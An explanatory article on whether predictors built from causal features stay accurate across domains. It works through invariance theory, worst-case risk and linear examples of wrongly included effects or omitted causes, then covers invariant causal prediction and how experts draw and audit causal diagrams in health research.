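# Wrongly identified causal features and the robustness of predictors

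## Why predict from causes, and what the promise assumes

A predictive model learns how a set of features relates to a target, the quantity to be predicted, usually written Y. People then apply the model to settings that its training data did not cover, such as another state, another hospital or a later year. A setting with its own distribution of data is called a domain, and a model's accuracy typically falls when it moves from one domain to another. One remedy proposed in research on causation is to use only the features that cause the target. The reasoning is that a cause keeps acting in the same way when its surroundings change, so predictions based on causes will stay accurate.

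Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, sorted 25 survey features by their causal relation to a diabetes diagnosis. The causes included education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The effects included high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke and health insurance. Insurance counts as an effect because treatment is expensive, so a diagnosis gives people a reason to get covered. Most of the remaining features, such as obesity and exercise, could plausibly be both causes and effects.

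Both causes and effects of diabetes can help predict it in the training data, but when conditions change, a model that relies on effects can fail where one that relies on causes still works. Suppose a neighbouring state starts handing out cheap blood-pressure pills. Many people with diabetes there now have normal blood pressure, so a model that treats normal pressure as evidence against diabetes will miss them. If instead more people in that state finish school, the mix of education levels changes, but a model that predicts from education stays right for each level as long as schooling affects diabetes as it did before.

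Predictors that use effects can also be robust, depending on what changes, according to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026). A symptom no longer serves to detect a disease if the way the disease produces it changes, but if only the prevalence of the disease changes, the old model of how it produces symptoms still works. The case for predicting from causes concerns one very broad class of changes.

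### Graphs, parents and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and without loops (hence its other name, directed acyclic graph or DAG). A variable with an arrow into Y is a causal parent of Y. A variable that Y influences is an effect of the target, which the machine-learning literature calls an anti-causal feature. Behind each variable in the graph stands an equation that gives its value as a function of its parents and some random noise. For the target,

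$$Y = f(X_{PA}, \varepsilon),$$

where $X_{PA}$ are the parents and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that moves Y. The function $f$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon$ together make up Y's mechanism.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) defines an intervention as the replacement of one or more of these equations while the others stay the same. For example, a law that raises the school-leaving age replaces the equation for education. An intervention need not be a planned experiment. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) treats differences between domains as interventions whose nature and location may be unknown. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both a feature and the target. Childhood poverty would be one if it shortened schooling, raised the later risk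 of diabetes and was not measured in the survey.

### The invariance claim

The distribution of Y given all of its parents is the same in every domain, as long as the domains differ only through interventions on variables other than Y. This property is called invariance, and the idea goes back at least to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The proof is trivial, as Bühlmann (2018) notes in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*. Once the parents' values are known, the remaining variation in Y comes from $f$ and $\varepsilon$, and neither depends on the domain. The proof requires the noise to be independent of the parents, and this is the only part that needs care.

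An effect of the target has no such protection. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, give a small example. A cause X produces the target, $Y = \alpha X + \varepsilon$, and the target produces an effect, $Z = \gamma Y + \eta$, where $\gamma$ differs from domain to domain. With both noise variances equal to 1, the best prediction from the two features together works out as

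$$E[Y \mid X, Z] = \frac{\alpha X + \gamma Z}{1 + \gamma^2}.$$

Both weights depend on the domain-specific number $\gamma$. A model that learned under one value of $\gamma$ therefore has the wrong weights on both Z and X under another value, even though X is a genuine cause. A model that uses X alone has the weight $\alpha$ in every domain, but within any single domain, adding Z would cut the error variance from 1 to $1/(1+\gamma^2)$.

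A set of features can be invariant without being causal parents. Peters and colleagues note that if all the available domains are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every subset of features is invariant. Stability may still be valuable in itself, and *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) defends the search for stable predictors even where no causal interpretation is available.

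### From stability to the worst case

Invariance promises that a predictor will behave alike everywhere, which is compatible with its being mediocre everywhere. The stronger result concerns worst-case risk, the largest expected error that a predictor can suffer over a stated set of domains. For linear models, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, write it as

$$b_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_{b} \max_{F \in \mathcal{F}} E_F\left[(Y - X^{\top} b)^2\right],$$

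where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every distribution that interventions on the features can produce. In words: take any candidate set of weights $b$, find the domain in which its expected squared error is largest, and write that error down. The weights with the smallest such number are the causal coefficients, which are zero for every feature that is not a parent.

Christiansen and colleagues give a decomposition that shows why, in a model where the noise adds to $f(X)$. For any predictor $g$, the risk under an intervention on the features is

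$$E[(Y - g(X))^2] = E[(f(X) - g(X))^2] + \text{Var}(\varepsilon) + 2E[\varepsilon\,(f(X) - g(X))].$$

If $g = f$, only the noise variance remains, whatever the intervention. When an intervention cuts every link between the features and the noise, for instance by assigning feature values at random, the last term vanishes, and the error of any other $g$ is the noise variance plus its squared distance from $f$. So if the set contains at least one such intervention, the worst-case error of $g$ cannot be lower than that of $f$.

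On the training distribution, the causal coefficients can never predict better than ordinary least squares, the standard regression fit, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that the difference is potentially large. They also remark that real perturbations are "seldom arbitrarily large". If someone knows how far conditions can move, a non-causal predictor designed for that range may do better within it, but Christiansen and colleagues prove that it can do worse than the causal predictor outside it. The causal predictor is therefore most attractive to people who know little about the changes ahead.

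### What the guarantee needs

For someone with a list of supposed causes in hand, the theory comes down to four requirements.

1. The features include every parent of Y.
2. No effect of Y, or other misidentified feature, sits among them.
3. Y's own mechanism is the same in the new domain as in the training data.
4. The shifts are strong enough for the worst case to matter.

The third assumption is easy to underrate. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. Class size is a cause in both states, but its effect differs. A subtler case comes from *Blood pressure lowering and risk of new-onset type 2 diabetes* (Nazarzadeh, Bidel and colleagues, 2021), which compared classes of blood-pressure drugs with placebo. ACE inhibitors reduced new diabetes by 16%, while thiazide diuretics raised it by 20% (a figure that rests almost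 wholly on indirect comparisons between trials). Both drugs lower blood pressure. Two regions with the same blood-pressure readings but different prescribing habits could therefore have different rates of diabetes, because the drugs also affect diabetes in ways that the readings don't capture. No amount of training data removes the assumption. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that invariance can be tested across the training domains but has to be assumed in a domain that has supplied no data.

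In the example with $\gamma$, how strongly $\gamma$ must vary for X alone to predict better depends on the value it varies around. When that value is zero, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that using X alone beats pooling all features, on average over new domains. When it is some other value, Z is informative in a fairly consistent way, and X alone wins only if the variation is large enough. Nastl and Hardt saw the same pattern in simulations, but on all 16 real tasks they tested, predictors trained on all features, regardless of causal role, did better than causal ones.

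### A cause need not be a parent

The first two requirements concern parents, the direct causes in a graph, while experts who draw up lists usually think about causes in general. A cause can have a large total effect but only a small direct one. *Mediators of the association between educational attainment and type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment. It estimated that 4.2 extra years of schooling roughly halve the odds of type 2 diabetes, and that about 84% of that effect runs through body mass index (BMI), television watching, smoking and blood pressure. In a graph that includes those four variables, the direct arrow from education to diabetes represents only the remaining 16%.

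The exact mediated share is uncertain. It drops to 64% without television and smoking, which may themselves affect schooling, and a conventional analysis of American survey data put it at 30%. Smoking's effect on diabetes also seems to be mediated largely by BMI. In *Genetic determinants of increased body mass index mediate the effect of smoking*, a 21% increase in the odds of diabetes shrank to 6% after adjustment for BMI.

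A variable's parents also depend on which other variables are in the graph. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) considers a chain in which X affects H and H affects Y. If H is dropped from the data, X becomes a parent of Y in the graph of the remaining variables. Invariance still holds, provided nothing intervenes on H. That condition is hard to meet when H is BMI. Suppose that in some domain cheap fast food has reached every social class, so that more education no longer goes with lower BMI. Diabetes still depends on BMI as before, but the distribution of diabetes given education has changed, and a predictor that uses education without BMI will be wrong there.

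Nastl and Hardt's strict list of causal features for diabetes includes education and former smoking but not obesity, because diabetes can also cause weight gain, for example through insulin therapy. Each feature on the list is defensible as a cause, but the list as a whole is probably not the set of parents. They acknowledge this danger, so they also tested a wider list of 17 "arguably causal" features.

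### Four errors

Mistaking an effect for a cause brings a $\gamma$ into the model, with the consequences worked out above. Blood pressure shows how hard it can be to tell causes from effects. Nastl and Hardt list it as an effect of diabetes, but Nazarzadeh and colleagues, pooling 19 randomised trials with 145,939 participants, found that lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg cut new cases of diabetes by 11%, which is strong evidence that it is also a cause. Genetic estimates in *Leveraging IgG N-glycosylation to infer the causality between T2D and hypertension* suggest effects in both directions, and *Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure* describes the dominant direction as contested. A graph without loops can include both arrows only if it splits blood pressure by date, with pressure before the onset of diabetes as a parent and pressure afterwards as an effect.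 A survey that records one value per person mixes the two. The proof by Peters and colleagues excludes feedback loops through the target, so it may not cover this example.

The opposite mistake is to leave a cause out. Its influence on Y then moves into the noise, and partly into the weights of any listed features that correlate with it. If the missing cause becomes more common, or its correlation with the listed features changes, the fitted relation changes too. Avoiding one mistake makes the other more likely, because a rule strict enough to keep effects off the list also excludes some parents, and loosening it to include those parents lets in some effects. Some extra features are harmless, since, as Borriero and colleagues point out, an invariant set stays invariant when a feature with no predictive value is added.

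If a hidden confounder affects both Y and its parents, invariance can fail even for the true parental set, as *Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out. Childhood poverty is again an example. In the training data, short schooling raises predicted risk partly because of schooling's own effect and partly because it is a sign of a poor childhood. After a reform that keeps every child in school until 18, years of schooling are a much weaker sign of childhood poverty. The reform leaves Y's mechanism unchanged but changes the distribution of Y given schooling. The worst-case argument still favours the true function $f$, since the decomposition above allows the noise to contain a confounder. But $f$ is hard to estimate, because an ordinary regression on the parents mixes the causal effect with confounding. Christiansen and colleagues note that in a linear Gaussian model with one feature, observational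 data alone cannot in general separate the two.

The remaining error concerns a cause that the data contain only as a noisy proxy, a measured variable that stands in for the real one. Suppose $Y = \beta X + \varepsilon$, but the data record $W = X + U$, where $U$ is independent measurement error. The regression of Y on W has slope $\beta\lambda$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(U)}.$$

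This $\lambda$ is the reliability ratio, the share of the measurement's variance that comes from the true quantity. It depends on how much X varies, and therefore on the domain. In a population where X varies more, $\lambda$ is higher and so is the correct slope for W, even if the instrument and the biology are the same. One blood pressure reading, for example, is a poor guide to a person's long-run level, so *Usual Blood Pressure and Risk of New-Onset Diabetes* (Emdin, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) related diabetes to "usual" pressure in a cohort of 4.1 million adults.

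A proxy can also be too coarse, even when it is measured accurately. *Investigating whether smoking and alcohol behaviours influence risk of type 2 diabetes* reviews evidence that former smokers seem to have a higher risk of diabetes than people who never smoked, and that this risk falls with the years since they quit. A yes-or-no column for former smoking doesn't record those years, so a "yes" indicates a smaller increase in risk in a population where most former smokers quit decades ago than in one where most quit recently.

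## What one wrong feature costs when conditions change

Two of the four errors are including an effect in the list of causal features and leaving a cause out of it. Small linear examples are enough to quantify the harm from each. In these examples, every variable has mean zero in training, all noise terms are independent with variance 1, and the training sample is so large that the fitted weights contain no estimation error, which means that any failure comes from the list.

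### An effect on the list

The earlier example with $\gamma$, now writing $C$ for the effect and $c$ for $\gamma$, is $Y = X + \varepsilon$ and $C = cY + \eta$, where $X$ has variance 1. The coefficient $c$ is 1 in training and can take any value elsewhere. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) describe a medical case of this kind in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. A model predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result. Doctors order more tests for sick people, so the order alone is informative, but how informative depends on the hospital's testing policy.

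Someone who lists only X predicts $Y$ by $X$ and has a mean squared error of 1 in every domain. Someone who takes C for a second cause gets the predictor $X/2 + C/2$. Its error is

$$Y - \frac{X}{2} - \frac{C}{2} = \frac{1-c}{2}X + \frac{2-c}{2}\varepsilon - \frac{1}{2}\eta,$$

and squaring and averaging gives

$$\text{MSE}(c) = \frac{(1-c)^2 + (2-c)^2 + 1}{4} = \frac{c^2 - 3c + 3}{2}.$$

At $c = 1$ the error is 0.5, half that of the correct list. It rises to 1.5 at $c = 0$, where C is unrelated to Y, and to 3.5 at $c = -1$. The error grows with the square of $c$, so the worst case over all domains is unbounded.

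If the noise is Gaussian, no one can detect the mistake from the training data, because the chain from X through Y to C implies exactly the same independences as the reverse chain from C through Y to X. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains that a wrong graph with the right independences predicts as well as the true one when there are no interventions. Someone who read the chain backwards would list C alone as a cause of Y and predict $2C/3$. The training error would be 0.67, lower than that of the correct list, but it would rise to 2.44 at $c = 0$ and to 6 at $c = -1$.

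### How far conditions must move before the mistake hurts

The predictor with C has the same error as the one with the correct list when $c^2 - 3c + 1 = 0$, which gives $c = (3 \pm \sqrt{5})/2$, or about 0.38 and 2.62. Between those values, the wrong list predicts better. The link from Y to C has to lose 62% of its strength before including C increases the error. The link can strengthen by even more before that happens, because a stronger link also makes C a clearer signal, and the error keeps falling until $c = 1.5$.

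Other changes to C also cancel the advantage if they are large enough. If C's average rises by $m$, perhaps because a new laboratory's instrument reads high, the error grows by $m^2/4$, so a rise of 1.41, about 0.8 of C's standard deviation in training, cancels the advantage. If only the noise in C grows, its variance has to triple to have the same effect.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, find the same pattern in a slightly different linear model. The unstable coefficient is 5 in training, and the predictor that relies on it does better within an interval around 5 but deteriorates rapidly outside it. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, tested only the two extremes. Their all-feature predictor had lower error when nothing changed, and their causal predictor had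 lower error when the other features' relation to the target reversed sign. If the causal feature in their equation is uncorrelated with the others, the two predictors have equal error when that relation is half as strong as in training.

If $c$ varies across domains with mean 1 and standard deviation $s$, the expected error of the predictor with C, averaged over domains, is $(1 + s^2)/2$. This stays below 1 until $s$ reaches 1, when the coefficient's standard deviation equals its mean. Subbaswamy and colleagues ran a similar simulation, drawing the unstable coefficient from wider and wider bell curves around its training value. The unstable predictor did better on average for about two thirds of the widths they tried, but its worst error was higher at every width.

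Another experiment used hourly bike rentals, with the seasons as domains. A model with all four weather features had an average error of 51 in seasons excluded from its training data, compared with 58 for a model with only humidity and wind speed, the pair an algorithm had selected as stable. But the full model's errors varied over a range of 105, compared with 35 for the smaller model. Nobody knows the true causal graph for bike rentals, so this is evidence about stable features rather than causes.

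The worst case depends on which domains count as possible. With no limit on the shift, the worst case in the testing example is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues call that implausible and consider a model that uses only age overly conservative when shifts are bounded. They suggest stating the limit in ordinary terms, such as a fall in the overall testing rate from 20% to 15%, and calculating the largest loss within it. In the linear example, if $c$ can only lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the worst error of the predictor with C is 0.875, so the list that wrongly includes C is better even by the worst-case standard.

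### A cause off the list

Now let $Y = X + Z + \varepsilon$, where X and Z are both causes with variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. With both on the list the error is 1 in every domain. Without Z, the regression gives X a weight of 1.5, because X gets the credit for the half of Z that it predicts. The error is then $Z - X/2 + \varepsilon$. In a domain where the correlation is $r$ and Z's mean has moved by $d$,

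$$\text{MSE} = 2.25 - r + d^2.$$

This is 1.75 in training. It rises to 2.75 if the correlation flips to −0.5, or if the correlation stays the same and Z's mean shifts by one standard deviation.

The increase from 1 to 1.75 comes from the part of Z that X cannot predict. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes a system that chooses experiments to learn the mechanisms of a given graph. The paper similarly treats a missing parent as setting a minimum loss that no choice of experiments can lower.

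As long as both variances stay at 1, a change in the correlation can raise the error to at most 3.25, because $r$ cannot fall below −1. Other changes make the worst-case error unbounded here too. A shift in Z's mean can increase the error without limit. So can a change that makes X uncorrelated with Z and much more variable, because the surplus weight of 0.5 adds a quarter of X's variance to the error.

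Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a well-known model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital tended to send asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the model had no record of who received it. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, before any patient had received intensive care, and it would have dangerously rated asthmatics as low-risk. Asthma was a legitimate feature, but the model omitted intensive care, which affected survival and whose correlation with asthma depended on admission policy. A model that included intensive care would have been stable under changes in that policy.

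Omitting a cause can also reduce accuracy without doing other harm. If Z's mean and its relation to X stay the same, the error is a mediocre but constant 1.75 in every environment. Whether that relation stays the same depends partly on why X and Z are correlated. If X influences Z, 1.5 remains the right weight however people change X, because it is X's total effect. If Z influences X, or something else influences both, a policy that acts only on X breaks the correlation. Peters and colleagues give a stricter condition under which a hidden cause is harmless: nothing intervenes on it or on its own causes, and nothing connects it to the listed causes. The listed causes then even keep their correct direct effects as weights.

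With Z missing, a weight of 1 on X, its direct effect, would give an error of 2 at every correlation. The fitted weight of 1.5 does better until the correlation drops below 0.25, so even here the training fit survives a moderate shift. (Finding the weight of 1 without data on Z is a problem of hidden confounding, which needs other methods.)

### Why a wrong list can be better or worse than all features

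Real lists of causal features can contain both mistakes, and the alternative to using such a list is usually a model that uses every feature. Combining the examples gives $Y = X + Z + \varepsilon$ and $C = cY + \eta$. The table shows the mean squared error of four predictors when one thing changes at a time. All four were trained at $c = 1$ and a correlation of 0.5.

| Features used | No change | C stops reflecting Y ($c = 0$) | Correlation of X and Z flips | Z's mean rises by 1 |
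|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z (correct list) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X (cause missing) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| X and C (cause missing, effect included) | 0.64 | 3.07 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| X, Z and C (all features) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The list with only X is wrong, but a predictor using it does better than one using all features when C breaks down. When the change concerns Z, its error is more than five times as large as that of the predictor using all features. We can't rank the two in general without an assumption about which part of the system will change. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) reports a similar result in simulations where the link between the disease and an additional variable changes. Whether using that variable helps depends on the model's parameters, the link's strength in training and the size of the shift.

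The list with both mistakes holds up surprisingly well in the last two columns. C responds to everything that moves Y, including the missing Z, so it provides some of the information lost by omitting Z. A rise of 1 in Z's mean adds only 0.13 to the error when the list includes C, compared with 1 when it doesn't. Including effects of Y also helps when Y's own mechanism changes, because they respond to that change too. Such a change violates the third requirement, and no list of causes can correct for it. If Y rises by 1 for reasons outside the graph, the error doubles to 2 with the correct list but rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 with all features.

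Omitting a causal feature also moves the break-even point. A predictor that uses all features loses its advantage over the correct causal list once $c$ has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but it keeps its advantage over the list without Z until $c$ is about 0.10. So a causal predictor that is missing one feature may need a much larger shift to come out ahead than the theory, which assumes a complete list, would suggest. When using all features gives better results in a comparison, the reason may be the missing feature rather than a failure of the theory.

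### Mistakes that remove the guarantee, and mistakes that do not

Most published theorems about worst-case risk assume a correct graph. For example, *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) learns its graph from patient data and, assuming this graph is correct, proves that predicting from the parents is optimal in the worst case. Such a theorem gives no bound for a graph that is nearly right. The examples above suggest that no bound in terms of the number of mistakes could exist, since a single mistake can make the worst-case risk infinite.

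The mildest mistake is to include a surplus feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the target. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, such a feature should end up with a weight near zero, while a reversed arrow is the most damaging error. *Asymmetric Graph Error Control with Low Complexity in Causal Bandits* (2024), which studies a learner that repeatedly picks interventions and observes their results, proves that in the linear case the expected weight of a surplus feature is exactly zero, provided the feature list includes every true parent of the target and none of its descendants. The condition about parents matters in practice. Suppose the parent Z is missing and the list contains a surplus feature W, equal to Z plus noise of variance 1. The regression then gives W a weight of 0.43, which lowers the training error from 1.75 to 1.43 but makes the predictor sensitive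 to any change in how W relates to Z.

Including an effect of the target is not always harmful either. If nothing ever disturbs C's equation, $c$ stays at 1 and the predictor with C has an error of 0.5 whatever happens to X. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) prove a general version in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, for settings where people change their own features in response to a predictor, as when a driver picks a car of another colour to get a cheaper insurance quote. Starting from the target's parents, adding the effects that no intervention can reach, together with those effects' other causes, does not raise the expected error in any domain. They also construct a case where an effect is downstream of an intervention but only weakly affected by it, and using that effect improves prediction in every possible domain. The guarantee no longer holds if the predictor uses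 an effect whose own mechanism can change a great deal.

Credit scoring has a real example of such a dangerous feature. Card holders can add other people to their accounts as authorised users, and a good account then improves the added person's credit record. Kühne and colleagues describe companies that sell places on strangers' accounts, which raises the buyer's score without making repayment more likely. They cite an estimate that one added account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit class. Dropping the feature did not change overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but it significantly reduced accuracy for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that it would exclude these accounts, but after warnings that this might breach lending rules, it reduced their weight instead.

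The same researchers ran a test on a physical device, a tunnel with a controllable light source and several sensors. The available partial causal graph suggested that only the light's colour settings were safe to use. Statistical tests contradicted that graph, probably because something unrecorded, such as background light, influences all the sensors. A predictor that used only the colour settings remained hard to manipulate, but it had a higher error than one that also used two sensors. The predictor that used all the features did worst when the manipulation was strong. In this case, relying on the wrong graph reduced accuracy but not stability.

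### How small error rates add up

The guarantee applies to the whole list of features, but experts and algorithms usually judge features one at a time. If each judgement is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of getting all of 12 features right is $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, and the expected number of mistakes is 1.2. With 25 features, as in the diabetes survey, the chance falls to 7%. For a 50% chance of getting all 12 right, each judgement has to be right 94.4% of the time, and for an 80% chance, 98.2%.

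Assuming that the judgements are independent is convenient but probably unrealistic. A single misunderstanding about whether a survey recorded blood pressure before or after the diagnosis, for example, can lead someone to mislabel several features. For the same error rate, more lists are free of errors when mistakes cluster. If the 12 judgements were always all right or all wrong, the chance of a perfect list would be 90%, and the other 10% of lists would be wrong about every feature.

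The 12 judgements also do not matter equally. Suppose four of the features are causes, four are effects and four are irrelevant. The chance that the list includes no effects is $0.9^4$, or 66%, and the chance that it includes every cause is the same. Both hold 43% of the time, and in those cases a mistake about the irrelevant features does no lasting harm. Suppose a cautious analyst then adopts a stricter rule that includes each effect only 2% of the time but misses each cause 25% of the time. The chance of a list without effects rises to 92%, the chance of a list with every cause drops to 32%, and the chance of both falls to 29%. The stricter rule makes sense if the analyst expects the effects to change and the missing causes to stay the same, but it makes matters worse if the analyst expects the opposite.

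### What invariant causal prediction still guarantees when its model is wrong

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced, tests every subset of the features for invariance across the training domains and keeps only the features that all the accepted subsets share. If its assumptions hold and the tests run at the 5% level, the chance that the output contains even one feature that is not a parent is at most 5%. In simulations over 100 settings, the method kept to that limit, whereas the false-selection rates of all the competing methods reached 40% or more. Bühlmann notes that the guarantee holds even if the domains contain no real perturbation, although the method then has little power to find anything.

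A method that returns only the features found in every invariant set can avoid false causes but omit true ones, and the features it returns may not support a stable predictor. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) gives an example in which the target's two parents form one invariant set and a third feature forms another by itself. The two sets have no features in common, so the method returns nothing. In another graph, it returns one feature that appears in every invariant set but is not invariant by itself.

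When the method's assumptions fail, the result depends on whether any set of features is still invariant. There is generally no such set if a hidden cause of the target differs between domains, or if the domains affect the target directly. Tests with enough power then reject every set, so the method returns an empty set and makes no false claim. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) simulated a hidden cause that shifts between domains, and the selected sets included non-parents of the target less often as the sample size grew. False selections are more likely in small samples, because a weak test can fail to reject a set that is not invariant.

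In other cases some set of features is invariant but the set of true parents is not, for example because a hidden confounder links a parent to the target. The output may then include features that are not parents. Peters and colleagues prove that it still contains only ancestors (direct or indirect causes) of the target and none of its effects. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. It also assumes ideal tests; with real ones, the result holds with high probability.

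So a wrongly listed effect is the mistake least likely to survive, but the method misses causes as a result. These omissions can greatly increase prediction error. In the example where Z is unrecorded and its mean differs between the training domains, neither X nor the empty set is invariant, so the method returns an empty list. Someone who relied on that list would predict the average of Y for everyone. When the correlation is still 0.5 and Z's mean is unchanged, this gives an error of 4, compared with 1.75 for the regression on X alone. A shift in Z's mean adds the same $d^2$ to both errors.

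## How experts draw causal diagrams, and how far they agree

Invariant causal prediction needs data from several domains, and it may return nothing. The other common source of a causal list is subject experts, who draw a causal graph that an analyst reads the list from. Much of the guidance on drawing these graphs comes from epidemiology, where the aim is usually to estimate the effect of one exposure, such as a drug, on one outcome. The graph shows which confounders (variables that influence both exposure and outcome) the analysis has to adjust for. Someone building a predictor wants the parents of the outcome instead, so some of the advice needs changing.

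### Drawing a diagram

Experts start by choosing variables. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, advise them to choose regardless of which data are available, and to be specific, for example by writing "years of schooling" instead of "education". A cause that nobody recorded then still appears in the diagram, marked as unmeasured. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, count the omission of unmeasured variables among the main weaknesses of published diagrams, and they want diagrams to leave room even for causes that nobody has thought of yet. When a diagram shows an unmeasured variable with an arrow into the target, readers can expect the list of parents available to a predictor to be incomplete.

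Experts then draw the arrows. A cause has to precede its effects, so putting the variables in time order rules out one of the two possible arrows between each pair. In *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020) recommend assuming that all the remaining arrows exist and deleting only those whose absence someone can defend, because an arrow allows for an effect of any size, whereas a missing arrow means that the effect is exactly zero.

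This rule also works for a predictor when the time order is known, since extra features do little harm on an otherwise correct list. It's risky when the order is uncertain, as with blood pressure and diabetes, because an arrow drawn as a precaution could add an effect of the target to the list.

Each arrow also needs a justification. Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, propose a fixed series of checks:

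1. Does the supposed cause come before the effect?
2. Is the relationship plausible?
3. Does any formal theory support it?
4. If everyone in the sample had been exposed, would the average outcome differ from what it would have been if no one had?

The reviewers remove an arrow if it fails either of the first two checks. A lack of theory is not enough to remove it, since an effect can exist before anyone has a theory of it. They then put the reverse arrow through the same checks, and publish a log of every decision with the diagram. If both arrows remain, they mark the relationship as bidirectional, as they probably would for blood pressure and diabetes. Ferguson and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with such doubtful arrows reversed or removed, to see whether the results change.

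### Workshops, literature reviews and crowds

Rodrigues and colleagues ran a workshop on English primary care's online consultations, in which patients and health professionals exchange written messages. The 20 participants included patients, doctors, a nurse, a pharmacist, researchers, health service commissioners and industry representatives. They worked in three groups, first sketching a causal diagram with many outcomes and then refining it for one. The research team separately drew diagrams from the literature, sent them to the participants for comment and merged them with the workshop diagrams.

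The workshop lasted two and a half hours, which was too short. The plan was to start with every possible arrow and ask which ones could be removed, but most of the discussion was spent naming confounders, and the research team had to fill in many of the arrows afterwards. The participants reviewed the result by email. A diagram described as expert-drawn may therefore reflect many of the organisers' own judgements.

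Ferguson and colleagues' protocol, ESC-DAGs, builds a causal diagram from published studies instead. For each study, reviewers draw what its authors implicitly assumed, with every control variable shown as a cause of both exposure and outcome. They apply the checks above to each arrow and combine the surviving arrows from all the studies into one graph. In a made-up example, a study of whether parents' past drinking affects their teenage children's drinking controls for the teenagers' use of other substances. That use cannot have caused the parents' earlier drinking, so the reviewers reverse the arrow, and the supposed confounder becomes a step on the path from parents' drinking to children's drinking. Controlling for it would have removed part of the effect the study set out to measure.

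Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol makes judgements visible but not objective. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a scoping review of such methods, adds that the protocol quickly becomes infeasible when the literature is large. It recommends listing the common causes used in similar studies and then discussing them with a group of experts, although it found little guidance on how to consult the experts.

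Crowd methods divide the work among many people who each know part of the system. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite a network of 394 variables built from the judgements of roughly 100 participants. They say an analyst can combine people's answers by building a graph for each person and merging the graphs, or by pooling the raw answers in a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is and how much each person knows about it. Pooling needs more computation but makes better use of partial knowledge, such as that of a lung specialist who understands smoking-related disease but has no view on the risks of travel.

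Any method of consulting experts needs a rule for combining their lists, and the rule affects which mistakes remain. Suppose three experts judge independently, and each misses a given cause 20% of the time and wrongly includes a given effect 10% of the time. A final list of everything that anyone named misses the cause only 0.8% of the time but includes the effect 27% of the time. A majority vote misses the cause 10% of the time and includes the effect 3% of the time. Rodrigues and colleagues kept every confounder that either side had named, which makes sense when the main worry is unadjusted confounding. A majority vote is safer for a predictor that has to stay accurate despite changes in the target's effects.

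### What audits of published diagrams found

*Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examines how researchers follow such procedures in practice. Deng and Du searched the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ* for original studies that used a causal diagram to select variables, and found 72 diagrams in 66 studies. Each of them independently screened the studies and extracted the data.

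Only 11 of the 72 diagrams (15%) came with citations for their arrows. Another 11 came with a statement that evidence existed but no reference, and the remaining 50 had neither. Researchers reported involving experts for 15% of the diagrams and drawing the diagram at the design stage for 36%. The true rates of expert involvement and early drafting may be higher, since these figures count only what was reported, but readers have only the report to judge a diagram by.

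In 39 cases (54%), the variables in the analysis did not match those that the diagram implied. In 19 studies, researchers did not adjust for some confounders in their own diagram, mostly because the data were missing. In 23, they adjusted for variables that the diagram gave no reason to include, and seven of these used variables that were not in the diagram at all. Deng and Du did not examine how much the mismatches changed the results. The same could easily happen with a predictor. If experts name a parent and the modeller drops it because the data are missing, the model has the same faults as one built from an incomplete list of parents, however good the diagram was.

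The earlier review by Tennant and colleagues covered 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that mentioned causal diagrams or cited a popular program for drawing them. Only 144 (62%) made a diagram available. Of those, 6% cited support for at least one arrow, and 37% included any unmeasured variable in their largest diagram. None of the 234 articles reported checking a diagram against the data, although many missing arrows imply independences that researchers can test statistically. The later audit found that 15% cited evidence, but it covered only four prestigious journals, so the rise from 6% is not good evidence of progress.

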